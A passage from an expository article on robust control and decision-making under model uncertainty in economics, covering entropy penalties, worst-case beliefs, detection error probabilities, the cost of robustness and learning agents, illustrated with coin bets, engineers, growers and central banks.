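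For a given action, the two criteria share the same worst-case models. As the entropy limit *η* grows, the worst-case payoff falls, steeply at first and then more slowly. The rate of this fall at any limit equals the penalty *θ* at which a multiplier adversary would choose the same distribution. In the coin example, an entropy limit of 0.0204 lets the adversary raise the chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.5, which reduces the expected payoff of a bet on tails to 0. The payoff is then falling at a rate of 4.93 per unit of entropy, so an adversary facing a penalty of 4.93 also chooses 0.5.

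Even so, the two criteria can rank plans differently, because a fixed limit corresponds to a different *θ* for each plan, and a fixed *θ* to a different limit. The difference is clearest for small bets. Suppose the coin bettor can choose any stake *s* up to 1. Under a limit above 0.0204, a bet on tails has a negative worst-case payoff at every stake, so the agent refuses to bet on tails. Under the multiplier criterion, a small bet on tails is worth roughly 0.2*s* − 0.48*s*²/*θ*. The first term is larger when *s* is small, so the agent always accepts a small enough bet. QuantEcon's graphs of the two sets of preferences show the same contrast, since the indifference curves have a kink where the agent's consumption is certain only under the constraint criterion.

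Hansen and colleagues nevertheless prove that for every entropy limit there is a penalty that produces the same best action. Every penalty likewise has a matching limit when it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary moves first. This condition fails for the coin bettor who can only bet 1 or nothing. With *θ* = 3, this bettor bets on tails, and the worst-case chance of heads is 0.56. An agent whose limit equals the relative entropy of that worst case doesn't bet. The mismatch disappears if the bettor can vary the stake. With *θ* = 3, the best stake is then 0.61 and the worst-case chance of heads is exactly 0.5. The same stake is also optimal for an agent with the matching limit of 0.0204.

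### Many periods and discounted entropy

Most economic decisions affect later ones. Let *x* be the state, such as a household's savings, and let the nominal model *q* give the distribution of the next state *x*′ for each current state and action. The discount factor *β*, a number below 1, sets how much next period counts relative to this one. The multiplier criterion then takes the recursive form

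$$V(x) = \max_a \left\{ u(x,a) + \beta \min_p \Big( E_p[V(x')] + \theta R(p\|q) \Big) \right\}.$$

The minimisation inside is the one-period problem again, with the value of the next state in place of the payoff. The same derivation therefore applies, and

$$V(x) = \max_a \left\{ u(x,a) - \beta\theta \ln E_q\!\left[e^{-V(x')/\theta}\right] \right\}.$$

An agent can solve this problem by working backwards, as in ordinary control, and the problem becomes ordinary control as *θ* grows without limit. In each period the adversary shifts probability towards states from which the future looks bad. These may include states that are not bad in themselves, such as having low savings in a year without an emergency.

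In the linear systems used in control engineering, Hansen and Sargent let the adversary shift the mean of the random shocks. If a shock is normal with variance *s*² and the shift is *w*, the relative entropy is *w*²/(2*s*²), so the penalty is proportional to the square of the disturbance, as in the engineers' game. Because the shift may depend on past states, it can represent errors in the dynamics, such as a slow effect of interest rates on inflation that the nominal model omits, as well as bad luck.

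Over many periods, the agent adds up the charges and discounts them at the same rate as the payoffs. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the total as

$$R_\beta(p\|q) = (1-\beta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t R(p_t\|q_t),$$

where *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the probabilities that the two models give to whole histories up to period *t*. The relative entropy of a history is the sum of the average relative entropies added in each of its periods. Collecting terms therefore turns the expression into the relative entropy added in period *t*, times *βᵗ*, summed over all periods.

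Discounting relative entropy lets the adversary use errors that never go away. If the true coin has a 0.6 chance of heads and the nominal one 0.4, each toss adds 0.081 to the relative entropy, so the undiscounted total is infinite. The adversary could then use only errors that fade out over time, which would leave long-run averages unchanged. With *β* = 0.95, the permanent error has a total of 0.081/0.05, or 1.62, so the adversary can use it. Hansen and colleagues include such errors deliberately. An agent with unlimited data would eventually detect them, but an agent who cares mostly about the next few years has to act before then. Sargent called this a race between a discount factor and a learning rate. Discounting payoffs and entropy at the same rate also keeps the agent's caution steady. If only payoffs were discounted, distortions in the far future would be penalized too heavily for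 the adversary to use, and the agent would plan to trust its model more and more over time, whatever the evidence.

A single entropy limit for the whole future is harder to handle because the agent has to track how much of the limit the adversary has left, which adds a state variable. Larry Epstein and his co-authors Zengjing Chen and Martin Schneider objected that such an agent may also change its ranking of plans as time passes. If the adversary could choose again each period from all the models that met the original limit, it would pick one under which the events seen so far had been very unlikely. Relative entropy weights later distortions by the probability of reaching them, so a distortion that follows an event unlikely under that model uses very little of the limit, and the adversary can make it very large. Epstein and his co-authors proposed a separate limit for each period and event,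 much as Mannini and Rawlings later did for disturbances in engineering.

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, reply that it makes little sense to distort the probabilities of events that have already happened. Their agent carries the remaining entropy forward as a fixed amount, which the adversary may use only to distort the probabilities of future events. The agent then sticks to its plans and can still work backwards, though they concede that this requires a form of commitment. The multiplier criterion avoids the problem because the penalty *θ* on the adversary's distortions is the same in every period, so the agent has no remaining limit to track.

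## Robust choices as Bayesian choices under pessimistic beliefs, 2000 to 2011

The adversary in Hansen and Sargent's criterion picks the worst-case model for each plan the agent considers. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show that under certain conditions an agent who believed the worst-case model for the robust plan, and had no concern for robustness, would choose the same plan.

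In the engineer's one-period problem, with a starting deviation of 1 and a penalty of 2, the robust control was −2/3 and the worst disturbance was 1/3. An engineer who is certain that the disturbance will be 1/3 minimises *u*² + (1 + *u* + 1/3)² and chooses the same control, −2/3.

### Who moves first

In the robust problem the agent chooses first and the adversary responds. If they swap places, the agent can adapt to the adversary's choice, so it does at least as well:

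$$\max_a \min_p \Big\{E_p[u(a,y)] + \theta R(p\|q)\Big\} \;\le\; \min_p \max_a \Big\{E_p[u(a,y)] + \theta R(p\|q)\Big\}.$$

Suppose the two sides are equal and both players have a best choice. Then there is an action *a*\* and a distribution *p*\* such that *p*\* is the worst model for *a*\* and *a*\* is the best action against *p*\*. The penalty θR(*p*\*‖*q*) does not depend on the action, so *a*\* maximises ordinary expected payoff under *p*\*.

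The adversary's side rarely prevents equality, because expected payoff is linear in *p* and relative entropy is convex. On the agent's side, equality usually requires payoffs that are concave in the action and a choice of intermediate actions. The coin bettor who can only bet 1 or nothing has no intermediate actions. With *θ* = 3, betting on tails is worth 0.036 to this bettor, but anyone who believed the worst-case chance of heads for that bet, 0.56, would bet on heads. If the adversary had to move first, it would choose a fair coin and the value would be 0.061.

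The gap closes if the bettor can choose any stake up to 1, since both orders then give 0.061. But the worst case is a fair coin, on which every stake has an expected payoff of 0, so believing the coin is fair doesn't single out the best stake of 0.61. By contrast, the engineer's control is the only best response to the worst disturbance, because each extra unit of effort adds a larger penalty than the last.

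The exchange can also fail because the penalty is too low. For penalties between 1/2 and 1, the game in which the adversary moves first still has a solution, and the meaningless numbers that the engineer's formula gave are that solution.

With many periods, the exchange has to work at every date and in every state, and the belief must be specified carefully. A household's adversary might make job loss more likely when savings are low. A household that took this literally would save more to keep its job. Hansen and colleagues avoid this by making the worst-case probabilities depend on a copy of the state that follows the path the robust plan would produce. The household can't influence the copy, so it takes the risk of job loss as given and saves in the ordinary way. Its actual savings then equal the copy.

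### A belief that changes with the stakes

Savage's agent applies one belief about the coin to every bet, whereas the worst-case model depends on what the agent stands to lose and which options it has. Suppose the earlier bettor with *θ* = 3 can stake at most 0.3 instead of 1. The bettor stakes the full 0.3, and the worst-case chance of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.45, even though the coin and the evidence about it haven't changed.

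An observer therefore can't rely on this belief to predict what the agent will do when its options change. Someone who saw the small bets and concluded that the agent believed in a 0.45 chance would expect it to stake 1 when the cap rose to 1, but it would stake only 0.61. For the same reason, an economist can't estimate people's pessimistic beliefs under one tax policy and assume that they will hold the same beliefs under another, but has to solve the robust problem again. Hansen and colleagues call the slant in beliefs "context-specific".

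### Doubt, risk aversion and pessimism in the same choice

In a single choice, doubt about the model looks the same as extra dislike of risk. Hansen and colleagues prove that this also holds for plans that run over time. An agent who trusts its model would make the same plans if it had certain preferences from a family called recursive utility, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989 to separate dislike of risk from willingness to shift consumption over time.

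An investor's split between shares and a safe asset does not by itself show whether they doubt their model, are more averse to risk or expect lower returns. Suppose shares earn 7 percentage points a year more than the safe asset on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 who trusts these figures puts 0.07/(2 × 0.2²), or 87.5%, of their wealth into shares. *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism* (Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing, 2020) starts from a version of robustness in which doubt simply adds to risk aversion in this formula, so doubt of strength 2 halves the holding to about 44%. A trusting investor with a risk aversion of 4 would hold the same amount, as would one with a risk aversion of 2 who was sure that shares earned only 3.5 points more than the safe asset.

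Thomas Tallarini had shown in 2000 why the distinction matters for whole economies. When he made the households in a business-cycle model much more averse to risk, without changing their willingness to shift consumption over time, the reward for holding risky assets rose towards its level in American data, while output, consumption and investment moved almost as before. The required aversion was far stronger than people show towards gambles with known odds. Hansen and Sargent later reinterpreted much of it as doubt about how the economy grows, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

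### Choices that separate them

Decision theorists looked for choices that would tell these explanations apart. In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced *variational preferences*, which rank actions by

$$V(a) = \min_p \Big\{E_p[u(a,y)] + c(p)\Big\},$$

where *c* is any convex penalty that is zero for at least one distribution. A penalty of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives the maxmin criterion. A penalty of θR(p‖q) gives the multiplier criterion.

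Two of their conditions matter most. First, if the agent is indifferent between two gambles, it likes a lottery between them with known odds at least as much as either. Second, if each gamble is mixed with the same sure prize in the same proportions, the agent's ranking of the two mixtures must not change when a different sure prize replaces the first. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin theory also requires that the ranking stay the same when the proportions change, which is like scaling the stakes. The multiplier bettor accepts small bets on tails and refuses large ones, so it violates this stronger condition. In their own setting with several candidate models, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues find that the stronger condition rules out concern for misspecification.

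Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows that Savage's *sure-thing principle* singles out the multiplier criterion within this family. Under this principle, if two gambles pay the same in dry weather and differ only when it rains, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on what they pay in dry weather. A variational agent who obeys it must be using the multiplier criterion, provided that the agent considers at least three events possible and a technical continuity condition holds.

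The proof shows why the penalty is relative entropy. The sure-thing principle implies that the agent ranks actions by the average of some increasing function *φ* of the payoff, under a single distribution *q*. The variational conditions imply that adding the same amount *k* to every payoff leaves the rankings unchanged. Both can hold only if *φ*(*x* + *k*) is always a rescaled and shifted copy of *φ*(*x*), and the only concave functions with this property are straight lines and −exp(−*x*/*θ*). A straight line represents full trust in *q*, and the exponential gives the multiplier criterion, whose penalty is relative entropy. Any penalty other than relative entropy or the one that represents full trust violates the sure-thing principle.

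The result also shows that an agent's doubt can be detected from choices only if some bets have known odds. If none do, a multiplier agent behaves exactly like a trusting agent with a more curved utility function. Strzalecki illustrates this with another of Ellsberg's examples, in which two urns each hold 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each color and the other an unknown mixture. Most people don't care which color they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. An agent who is merely averse to risk values bets on the two urns equally. For a multiplier agent with *θ* = 1 and a nominal chance of one half, a bet that pays 1 is worth 0.5 on the known urn and 0.38 on the unknown one.

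An experimenter can also use the gap to measure *θ*. They first ask what sure amount a person would accept in place of the bet on the known urn, which gives the curvature of the person's utility. They then ask the same about the other urn, which gives *θ*. If the person has linear utility and would accept 0.45 in place of the bet on the other urn, *θ* is about 2.5.

This test works mainly in the laboratory, because financial markets offer few bets with known odds. It also cannot show that the person fears a wrong model. By Strzalecki's theorem, the same preferences could equally describe someone who trusts *q* but dislikes variation from the unknown urn more than variation from the known one.

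Ellsberg's urn with 90 balls is a harder case. The usual choices violate the sure-thing principle, so a multiplier agent who assigns a nominal probability to each color can't make them. The agent can make them if it instead treats the mixture of black and yellow balls as uncertain and trusts the odds of a draw from any given mixture.

### Whether anyone would defend the worst-case belief

Christopher Sims had objected to worst-case reasoning ten years earlier, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (Sims 2001). He accepts that it may describe how consumers choose a washing machine, but sees no reason to recommend it to a central bank. One of his complaints is that it violates the sure-thing principle. The maxmin criterion does violate the principle, but Strzalecki's theorem shows that the multiplier criterion does not.

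Sims also warns that an agent who applies worst-case reasoning separately to each choice can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This can happen to the multiplier agent too. Suppose it owns one ticket that pays 1 on heads and another that pays 1 on tails, so the pair always pays 1. If the nominal chance of heads is 0.4 and *θ* = 1, the agent values the tickets at 0.29 and 0.48 when it considers each alone. It would sell them separately for a total of 0.77 and lose 0.23 however the coin landed. An agent who considers everything it owns at once refuses these sales. Ordinary risk aversion leads to the same mistake when people value each bet alone.

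Sims's most searching complaint concerns the belief that a robust rule implies. If that belief obviously makes no sense, he would discard the result. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) worked out such a belief for four models that the European Central Bank used. They found the policy with the best worst case across the four, and then the prior weights on the models that would lead a Bayesian to choose it. Most of the weight falls on a single model.

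The coin example shows how the check works with a penalty. Suppose the nominal 0.4 chance of heads comes from four heads in ten tosses. For a bet on tails at *θ* = 5, the worst-case chance of heads is 0.50. A fair coin gives four heads or fewer in ten tosses 38% of the time, so that worst case is plausible. At *θ* = 1 the worst-case chance is 0.83, and a coin that biased gives four heads or fewer less than 0.3% of the time. An agent who used *θ* = 1 would be guarding against a coin it had good reason to rule out.

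Supporters of robust control accept this check. Maenhout and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good in 1952 and apply it to their own results. They reply to Sims that a worst-case model need only be a reasonable possibility, not the agent's best guess, and that a higher penalty will bring an absurd one back towards the nominal model.

Sims thought the opposite failure was more likely, where the worst case stays so close to the central model that the exercise gives false comfort. In the monetary-policy work he reviewed, economists hedged against errors in the coefficients of a linear model. But they took for granted how inflation affects output in the long run, and they ignored the danger of a deflation that a central bank can't stop once interest rates reach zero. He thought both problems were more important than errors in the coefficients.

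He illustrates a related problem with a simple example. Suppose a policymaker wants *ax* to equal a target *y* but knows only that *a* has a mean of 1 and a variance of, say, 0.25. Expected squared error is smallest at *x* = 0.8*y*, which is 0.88 for a target of 1.1. Macroeconomists often write such a model in terms of deviations from a normal state, here a target of 1 and *x* = 1. Uncertainty about *a* then reduces only the response to the deviation, and the answer is 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 1.08. This ignores the much larger error that the same uncertainty causes in the level.

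Robust control theorists have no good reply to this point. The adversary can change the probabilities of outcomes that the model describes, but it can't add a floor on interest rates to a model without one. Sims would keep worst-case calculations to find beliefs worth considering, and the decision-maker would then assess those beliefs directly.

### Pessimism in survey forecasts

If people act on pessimistic models, their forecasts may be pessimistic too. Maenhout and colleagues took forecasts of growth, inflation, industrial production and unemployment from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of about 40 financial institutions. They compared the average forecast with that of a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each series from the recent past of all of them, and interpreted the difference as pessimism or optimism. On average, the forecasters were too pessimistic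 about everything except inflation, and they became much more pessimistic in recessions.

A later version, *Robustness and Dynamic Sentiment* (Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing, 2021), used another survey for 1995 to 2018 and found waves of both pessimism and optimism. Pessimism after the 2008 financial crisis took years to fade. Relative entropy can't easily produce such waves, because when the shocks have the same distribution every period, the adversary chooses the same distortion each time and pessimism stays constant.

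They therefore replaced relative entropy with a wider family of measures. In the version that fits the data, the penalty on the adversary falls after bad news, which the pessimistic model predicted better than the nominal one did. The investor therefore doubts the nominal model more in bad times. In the 2020 calibration, the investor underestimates the extra return on shares by less than one percentage point in average conditions and by just over 1.5 points in bad ones, which is a defensible belief.

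Using household surveys, Bhandari, Borovička and Ho (2019), in *Survey data and subjective beliefs in business cycle models*, concluded that biased beliefs have large macroeconomic effects. Forecasts of share returns fit the theory less well. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2020), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, strongly reject the idea that respondents report pessimistically tilted forecasts, because the forecasts swing predictably between optimism and pessimism. An adversary who only lowers the agent's payoff can't explain the optimism, so Maenhout and colleagues had to add periods in which agents lean towards favourable models.

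The survey evidence also depends on what respondents report. An agent who doubts its model could report its nominal forecast in a survey and still act on the worst case, so an accurate forecast doesn't rule out doubt. A gloomy forecast doesn't establish doubt either, because it may be an ordinary mistake or the vector autoregression may be wrong.

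## How much doubt to allow and what it costs, 2003 to 2020

An agent who uses the multiplier criterion has to choose the penalty *θ*. If it is too low, the agent guards against models that its own data rule out, and if it is too high, the agent guards against almost nothing. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, proposed choosing it statistically, so that the agent fears a worst-case model only if it would be hard to tell from the nominal one with the available data.

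### Detection error probabilities

Rational expectations lets people dismiss any model that an infinite record of data would expose. Anderson and his co-authors let them dismiss only what a record of realistic length would expose. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a value of *θ*, solve the robust problem and write down the worst-case model for the chosen plan.
2. Simulate many samples from the nominal model, each as long as the real record. For each sample, select whichever of the two models makes it more probable, and count how often this selects the worst-case model by mistake.
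3. Simulate samples from the worst-case model and count how often the same test selects the nominal model.
4. Average the two error rates. The result is the *detection error probability*.
5. If it is too low, the worst case is too easy to rule out, so raise *θ* and start again. If it is higher than necessary, lower *θ*.

An error probability of one half means that the two models are identical and the test does no better than chance. For coins, one can calculate the error probability directly. Suppose the nominal chance of heads is 0.4 and the alternative is 0.6. After 25 tosses, the test selects 0.6 if there are 13 or more heads, and it errs about 15% of the time. After 100 tosses, it errs about 2% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to the worst-case models for a bet on tails.

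| Penalty *θ* | Worst-case chance of heads | Error after 25 tosses | Error after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 40% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 31% | 16% |
| 2.47 | 0.60 | 15% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1% | Below 0.01% |

An agent who has seen 25 tosses and accepts error probabilities down to 15% can set *θ* at about 2.47, the point at which it stops betting on tails. With 100 tosses, the same standard gives a *θ* of about 5, and the agent bets on tails.

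The error falls quickly because the test selects the more probable model, so its mistakes come from whichever model gives a sample the lower probability. The lower of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. For *T* independent observations and models *q* and *p*, the average error is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_y \sqrt{q(y)\,p(y)}\right)^{T}.$$

For the 0.4 and 0.6 coins the bracket is 0.98, so each toss lowers the bound by about 2%. The bound is 30% after 25 tosses and 6.5% after 100, two to three times the true error. Anderson and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for a wide class of continuous-time models. They also find it loose, but it rises and falls with the true error. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* shows how to compute the error exactly, without simulation, for common models of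 consumption with normal shocks.

The procedure does not determine which error probability is acceptable. In a model of monetary policy with 147 observations, Hansen and Sargent consider it reasonable to fear a worst case with an error probability of 25%. Anderson and his co-authors accept probabilities down to about 8%. In the coin example with 25 tosses, the agent bets under one of these limits but not the other.

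A second weakness is that the calculation uses the length of the record but not its contents. Suppose the nominal chance of heads is 0.4 and 100 tosses have produced 60 heads. The detection error between the 0.4 and 0.6 coins is 2%, the same as if there had been 40 heads. The agent would therefore conclude that it can safely ignore the 0.6 coin, which is the true one. Economists usually avoid this problem by fitting the nominal model to the same data, but that works only if some candidate model fits well.

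### Extreme risk aversion or moderate doubt

Economists first used the method on share prices. In American data, the quarterly return on shares above that on a safe asset averages about 0.25 of its standard deviation. The households in Tallarini's model needed a risk aversion of about 50 to demand that much extra return for the risk when consumption follows a random walk, in which every shock permanently changes the level of consumption.

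Doubt about the model can raise the reward in the same way. If the shocks are normal, the worst-case model shifts their mean by some number *w* of standard deviations, and the reward for risk rises by about *w*. The detection error over *T* quarters is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\sqrt{T}}{2}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 200 quarters of data, a *w* of 0.10 gives an error of 24%, a *w* of 0.20 gives 8%, and a *w* of 0.40 gives 0.2%. Anderson and colleagues concluded that plausible doubt explains a substantial part of the reward for holding shares, but not all of it.

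Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, then reinterpreted Tallarini's risk aversion as doubt and used detection errors to judge whether that doubt was excessive. A QuantEcon lecture of the same name recomputes their results, assuming 235 quarters of post-war data. In the lecture, a household with ordinary logarithmic utility and a worst-case model that has a 10% detection error behaves as if its risk aversion were 34. At 5%, the figure is 44. In the worst-case model at 10%, consumption grows only a little more slowly, by about 1.65% a year instead of 1.98%.

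These degrees of doubt account for about two thirds and nearly nine tenths of the observed reward. Explaining all of it requires the household to fear a model with a detection error of about 3%. Doubt therefore solves the whole puzzle only if it is still reasonable to fear such a model, and the theory doesn't determine whether it is.

The stronger evidence for their reading comes from comparing two models of consumption, a random walk in which shocks last forever and a model in which consumption gradually returns to a steady trend. At a detection error of 10%, the equivalent risk aversion is 34 in the random walk and 168 in the trend model. People's taste for risk shouldn't depend on which model an economist writes down. When Barillas and colleagues held the detection error fixed, the two models gave almost identical asset prices. The same reasoning implies that *θ* is not a fixed trait of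 a person and that an economist has to reset it for each environment.

The reinterpretation also changes what can be inferred from share prices about the harm recessions do. In QuantEcon's calculation at a 10% error, the household would give up 0.25% of its consumption to remove the known risk and a further 8.7% to be free of doubt about the model. A government that smoothed out ordinary fluctuations would provide only the 0.25% gain.

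Households in these models consume what the economy provides, so their doubt affects prices but not consumption. An agent who acts on its doubts can lose payoffs when the nominal model is right.

### The premium in the control problem

In the engineer's one-period problem, the robust control was −*θx*/(2*θ* − 1) instead of the trusting −*x*/2. If no disturbance comes, the robust rule raises the cost by a fraction of exactly

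$$\frac{1}{(2\theta-1)^2}.$$

This is 0.3% at *θ* = 10, 11% at *θ* = 2 and 69% at *θ* = 1.1. Moderate caution sacrifices little performance here, and the loss becomes large only near the point where the problem breaks down.

In return, the engineer gets some protection against harmful disturbances. For a starting state of 1 and *θ* = 2, the cost without a disturbance is 0.556 under the robust rule and 0.500 under the trusting rule. If the worst disturbance of 1/3 arrives, the cost is 0.889 under the robust rule and 0.944 under the trusting rule. The robust rule thus loses 0.056 in the first case and saves 0.056 in the second, and the two rules do equally well at a disturbance of 1/6. If a disturbance of 1/3 arrives in the helpful direction, the cost is 0.167 higher under the robust rule because the strong control was unnecessary.

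### Why a little doubt is usually cheap

The same pattern holds widely. Let *M*(*a*) be the mean payoff of action *a* under the nominal model and *S*(*a*) its variance. If *θ* is large compared with the spread of payoffs, one can expand the exponential in the multiplier criterion's closed form to second order, which gives

$$V(a) \approx M(a) - \frac{S(a)}{2\theta}.$$

A trusting agent chooses the action *a*₀ at the top of the curve *M*, where its slope is zero. The robust agent moves a little way down the curve towards lower variance. Setting the derivative of the right-hand side to zero shows that the size of the move is about

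$$|a - a_0| \approx \frac{|S'(a_0)|}{2\theta\,|M''(a_0)|}.$$

Since *M* is flat at the top, the mean payoff falls by about half of |*M*″| times the square of this move. The variance has a slope at *a*₀, so it falls in proportion to the move itself:

$$\text{mean lost} \approx \frac{S'(a_0)^2}{8\theta^2 |M''(a_0)|}, \qquad \text{variance saved} \approx \frac{S'(a_0)^2}{2\theta |M''(a_0)|}.$$

Halving the concern 1/*θ* therefore halves the variance saved but cuts the mean lost to a quarter.

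A grower plants an amount *a* at a cost of *a*²/2 and sells the crop at a price that is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the grower trusts this price distribution, they plant 1 and expect a profit of 0.5.

| Penalty *θ* | Amount planted | Mean profit lost | Variance saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.06% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.23% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4% | 36% |

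The variance *S* matters because an adversary who may move a small relative entropy *η* away from the nominal model can reduce the expected payoff by about √(2*ηS*). A grower whose payoff varies less can therefore lose less from an error of a given size. If the mean price turns out to be 0.8, the grower who planted 0.8 makes 0.32 and the one who planted 1 makes 0.30.

*Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization* (2018) proves the result for a large class of penalties besides relative entropy. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) finds a similar variance term when the adversary has a fixed limit. It also points out that the robust criterion penalizes only unexpectedly low returns, whereas the mean–variance rule for portfolios penalizes unexpectedly high ones just as much.

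In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) studied how robust choices perform on new data when the nominal model is the sample itself. They found that a little robustness significantly reduces the variance of the payoff on new data, while its effect on the mean is almost ten times smaller. They also found that analysts who set the amount of robustness from a standard confidence level, whatever the problem, can end up far too cautious. Using a fixed detection error has a similar defect, since it ignores how much the caution lowers the mean payoff. Someone choosing *θ* would do better to calculate the mean and variance for several values and look for the point beyond which more caution noticeably lowers the mean.

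### Where the argument fails

The argument holds only for a smooth payoff with a flat top, which the coin bet doesn't have. Suppose the nominal chance of heads, 0.4, is correct, so a bet on tails earns an average of 0.2 a round. The agent who can bet only 1 or nothing loses nothing by being cautious as long as *θ* is above 2.47. Below that, it doesn't bet, so it forgoes the whole 0.2 a round and may also stop learning about the coin.

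If the agent can choose any stake up to 1, its best stake is 0.203*θ* when *θ* is below 4.93. The expected payoff is proportional to the stake, so any cut in the stake lowers it by the same percentage. At *θ* = 3, the agent stakes 0.61 and gives up 39% of its expected winnings.

Linear payoffs are common in planning problems such as scheduling and loading. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim studied them in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), whose title became the usual name in operations research for what a planner gives up by hedging. They assume each uncertain number lies within a known range. A. L. Soyster's 1973 approach makes the plan work even if every number takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner choose how many numbers, Γ, can take their worst values together.

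A lorry can carry 1,000 kg, and its parcels nominally weigh 10 kg each but may be up to 1 kg lighter or heavier. A planner who trusts the nominal weight loads 100 parcels. Full protection assumes that every parcel weighs 11 kg, so only 90 fit, which is 10% fewer. Setting Γ = 30 allows for 30 parcels being 1 kg overweight, so the planner can load 97 (970 kg + 30 kg = 1,000 kg), 3% fewer than the nominal plan. If the errors are independent and symmetrically distributed around zero, the chance of overloading with 97 parcels is below exp(−30²/(2 × 97)), or about 1%.

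Each unit of Γ uses the same 1 kg of capacity, so the planner, unlike the grower, gives something up from the first unit. Giving up a little capacity still protects the plan well if errors are independent, because they largely cancel out. But if a faulty scale records every parcel as 1 kg lighter than it is, the 97 parcels weigh 1,067 kg and the plan fails. Full protection would have prevented this. The price of robustness therefore depends heavily on whether the planner can rule out errors that all go the same way.

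### Brainard's caution and the robust central bank

William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) is the classic argument that a policymaker with doubts should do less. When the strength of a policy instrument is uncertain, a larger action makes the outcome less predictable. Sims's policymaker was unsure how strongly its instrument worked, and for this reason went only 80% of the way to the target.

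Robust central banks often do the opposite. Hansen and Sargent used Laurence Ball's small model of an open economy, in which the bank sets interest rates to keep inflation and output stable. Ball assumed that each period's shocks are independent of the previous period's. Most of the bank's losses under the ordinary rule come from slow movements, so the adversary does the most damage by making shocks persist. The robust bank responds by moving interest rates more aggressively. This response does worse than the ordinary rule if Ball's model is right and better if shocks persist as feared.

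The engineer's problem, with a starting state of 1, shows that the difference comes more from which part of the model is in doubt than from using the worst case instead of Brainard's average. In the first case, the control may work at 0.5 or 1.5 times its assumed strength. In the second, the control works as expected, but without it the deviation would shrink to 0.5 or grow to 1.5 by the next period. An engineer who trusts the model uses a control of strength 0.50 in both cases. The table gives the best control for an engineer who considers both values equally likely and for one who guards against the worse of the two.

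| What the engineer doubts | Averaging over both values | Guarding against the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the control | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Persistence of the deviation | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Doubt about the control's effect weakens the response under both criteria. Doubt about persistence strengthens the worst-case response but doesn't change the response under averaging. The averaging engineer does respond more strongly when the problem lasts longer, because a deviation left in place may grow again. Over two periods, with persistence drawn afresh each time, the first control rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

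In the engineer's game, the multiplier adversary can add any disturbance, and the penalty for doing so does not depend on the control, so a smaller action does not limit the disturbance. In Brainard's problem, the possible error is proportional to the action, so a smaller action limits the damage. A central bank therefore has reason to move interest rates less if it mainly doubts how much they affect spending, and more if it mainly doubts how quickly inflation will fade.

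## Learning while doubting the model, 1998 to 2010

The robust agents described so far keep the same nominal model however much data they collect. Most real decision-makers revise their estimates. A central bank unsure how quickly inflation fades, for example, will update its estimate using each month's figures. Between 1998 and 2010, economists worked out how an agent can keep doubting its models while it learns.

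A small problem is enough to compare three kinds of learner. Suppose the coin bettor can either bet 1 on heads or stay out, and sees the result of a toss only in rounds when it bets. It considers the two original candidates, coins that land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.4, and puts weight *w* on the 0.9 coin. A bet on heads then has an expected payoff of *w* − 0.2, so in the last round a trusting agent bets if *w* is above 0.2.

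### Acting on the latest estimate

The economist David Kreps described the simplest learner in a lecture, *Anticipated Utility and Dynamic Choice* (1997), which appeared in a book the following year. Such an agent repeats five steps:

1. Estimate the model from all the data so far.
2. Treat the estimates as certain and final.
3. Work out the best plan for the whole future under them.
4. Carry out the first step of the plan.
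5. Observe what happens and return to step 1.

Kreps used the term *anticipated utility* for acting on a guess and revising it later. His opening example is a repeated game against a randomly chosen business student who has had two lectures on game theory. A full Bayesian would need a prior over every way she might respond to every history of play. It is far easier to guess how she plays, respond to that guess and revise it as the game goes on.

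When the agent takes the shortcut in step 2, it ignores its own uncertainty, among other things. Suppose a household thinks its yearly chance of losing a job is either 2% or 10%, with equal weights. If it treats the 6% average as the known rate for the next ten years, it calculates a 1.9% chance of losing a job in three or more of those years. The correct figure is 3.6%, because if the rate is really 10%, it is 10% in every year. The household therefore saves too little for repeated job losses.

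The agent also ignores the value of experimenting. If *w* is 0.18 and two rounds remain, a bet on heads now loses 0.02 on average. But the coin lands heads with probability 0.49, which raises *w* to 0.33 and makes a bet in the last round worth 0.13. After tails, the agent can stay out. The chance to learn is worth 0.064, which is more than the expected loss of 0.02. A full Bayesian, who plans for its own future learning, therefore bets whenever *w* is above 0.156 with two rounds left, and whenever it is above 0.106 with four rounds left. The agent that uses the shortcut stays out at any *w* below 0.2 and never sees another toss.

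The full Bayesian still assumes that one of its two candidate models is true when it calculates the value of experimenting. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the tosses favour the 0.4 coin, so in a long game the full Bayesian also ends up staying out, even though betting on heads would earn an average of 0.2 a round.

### A central bank that keeps re-estimating

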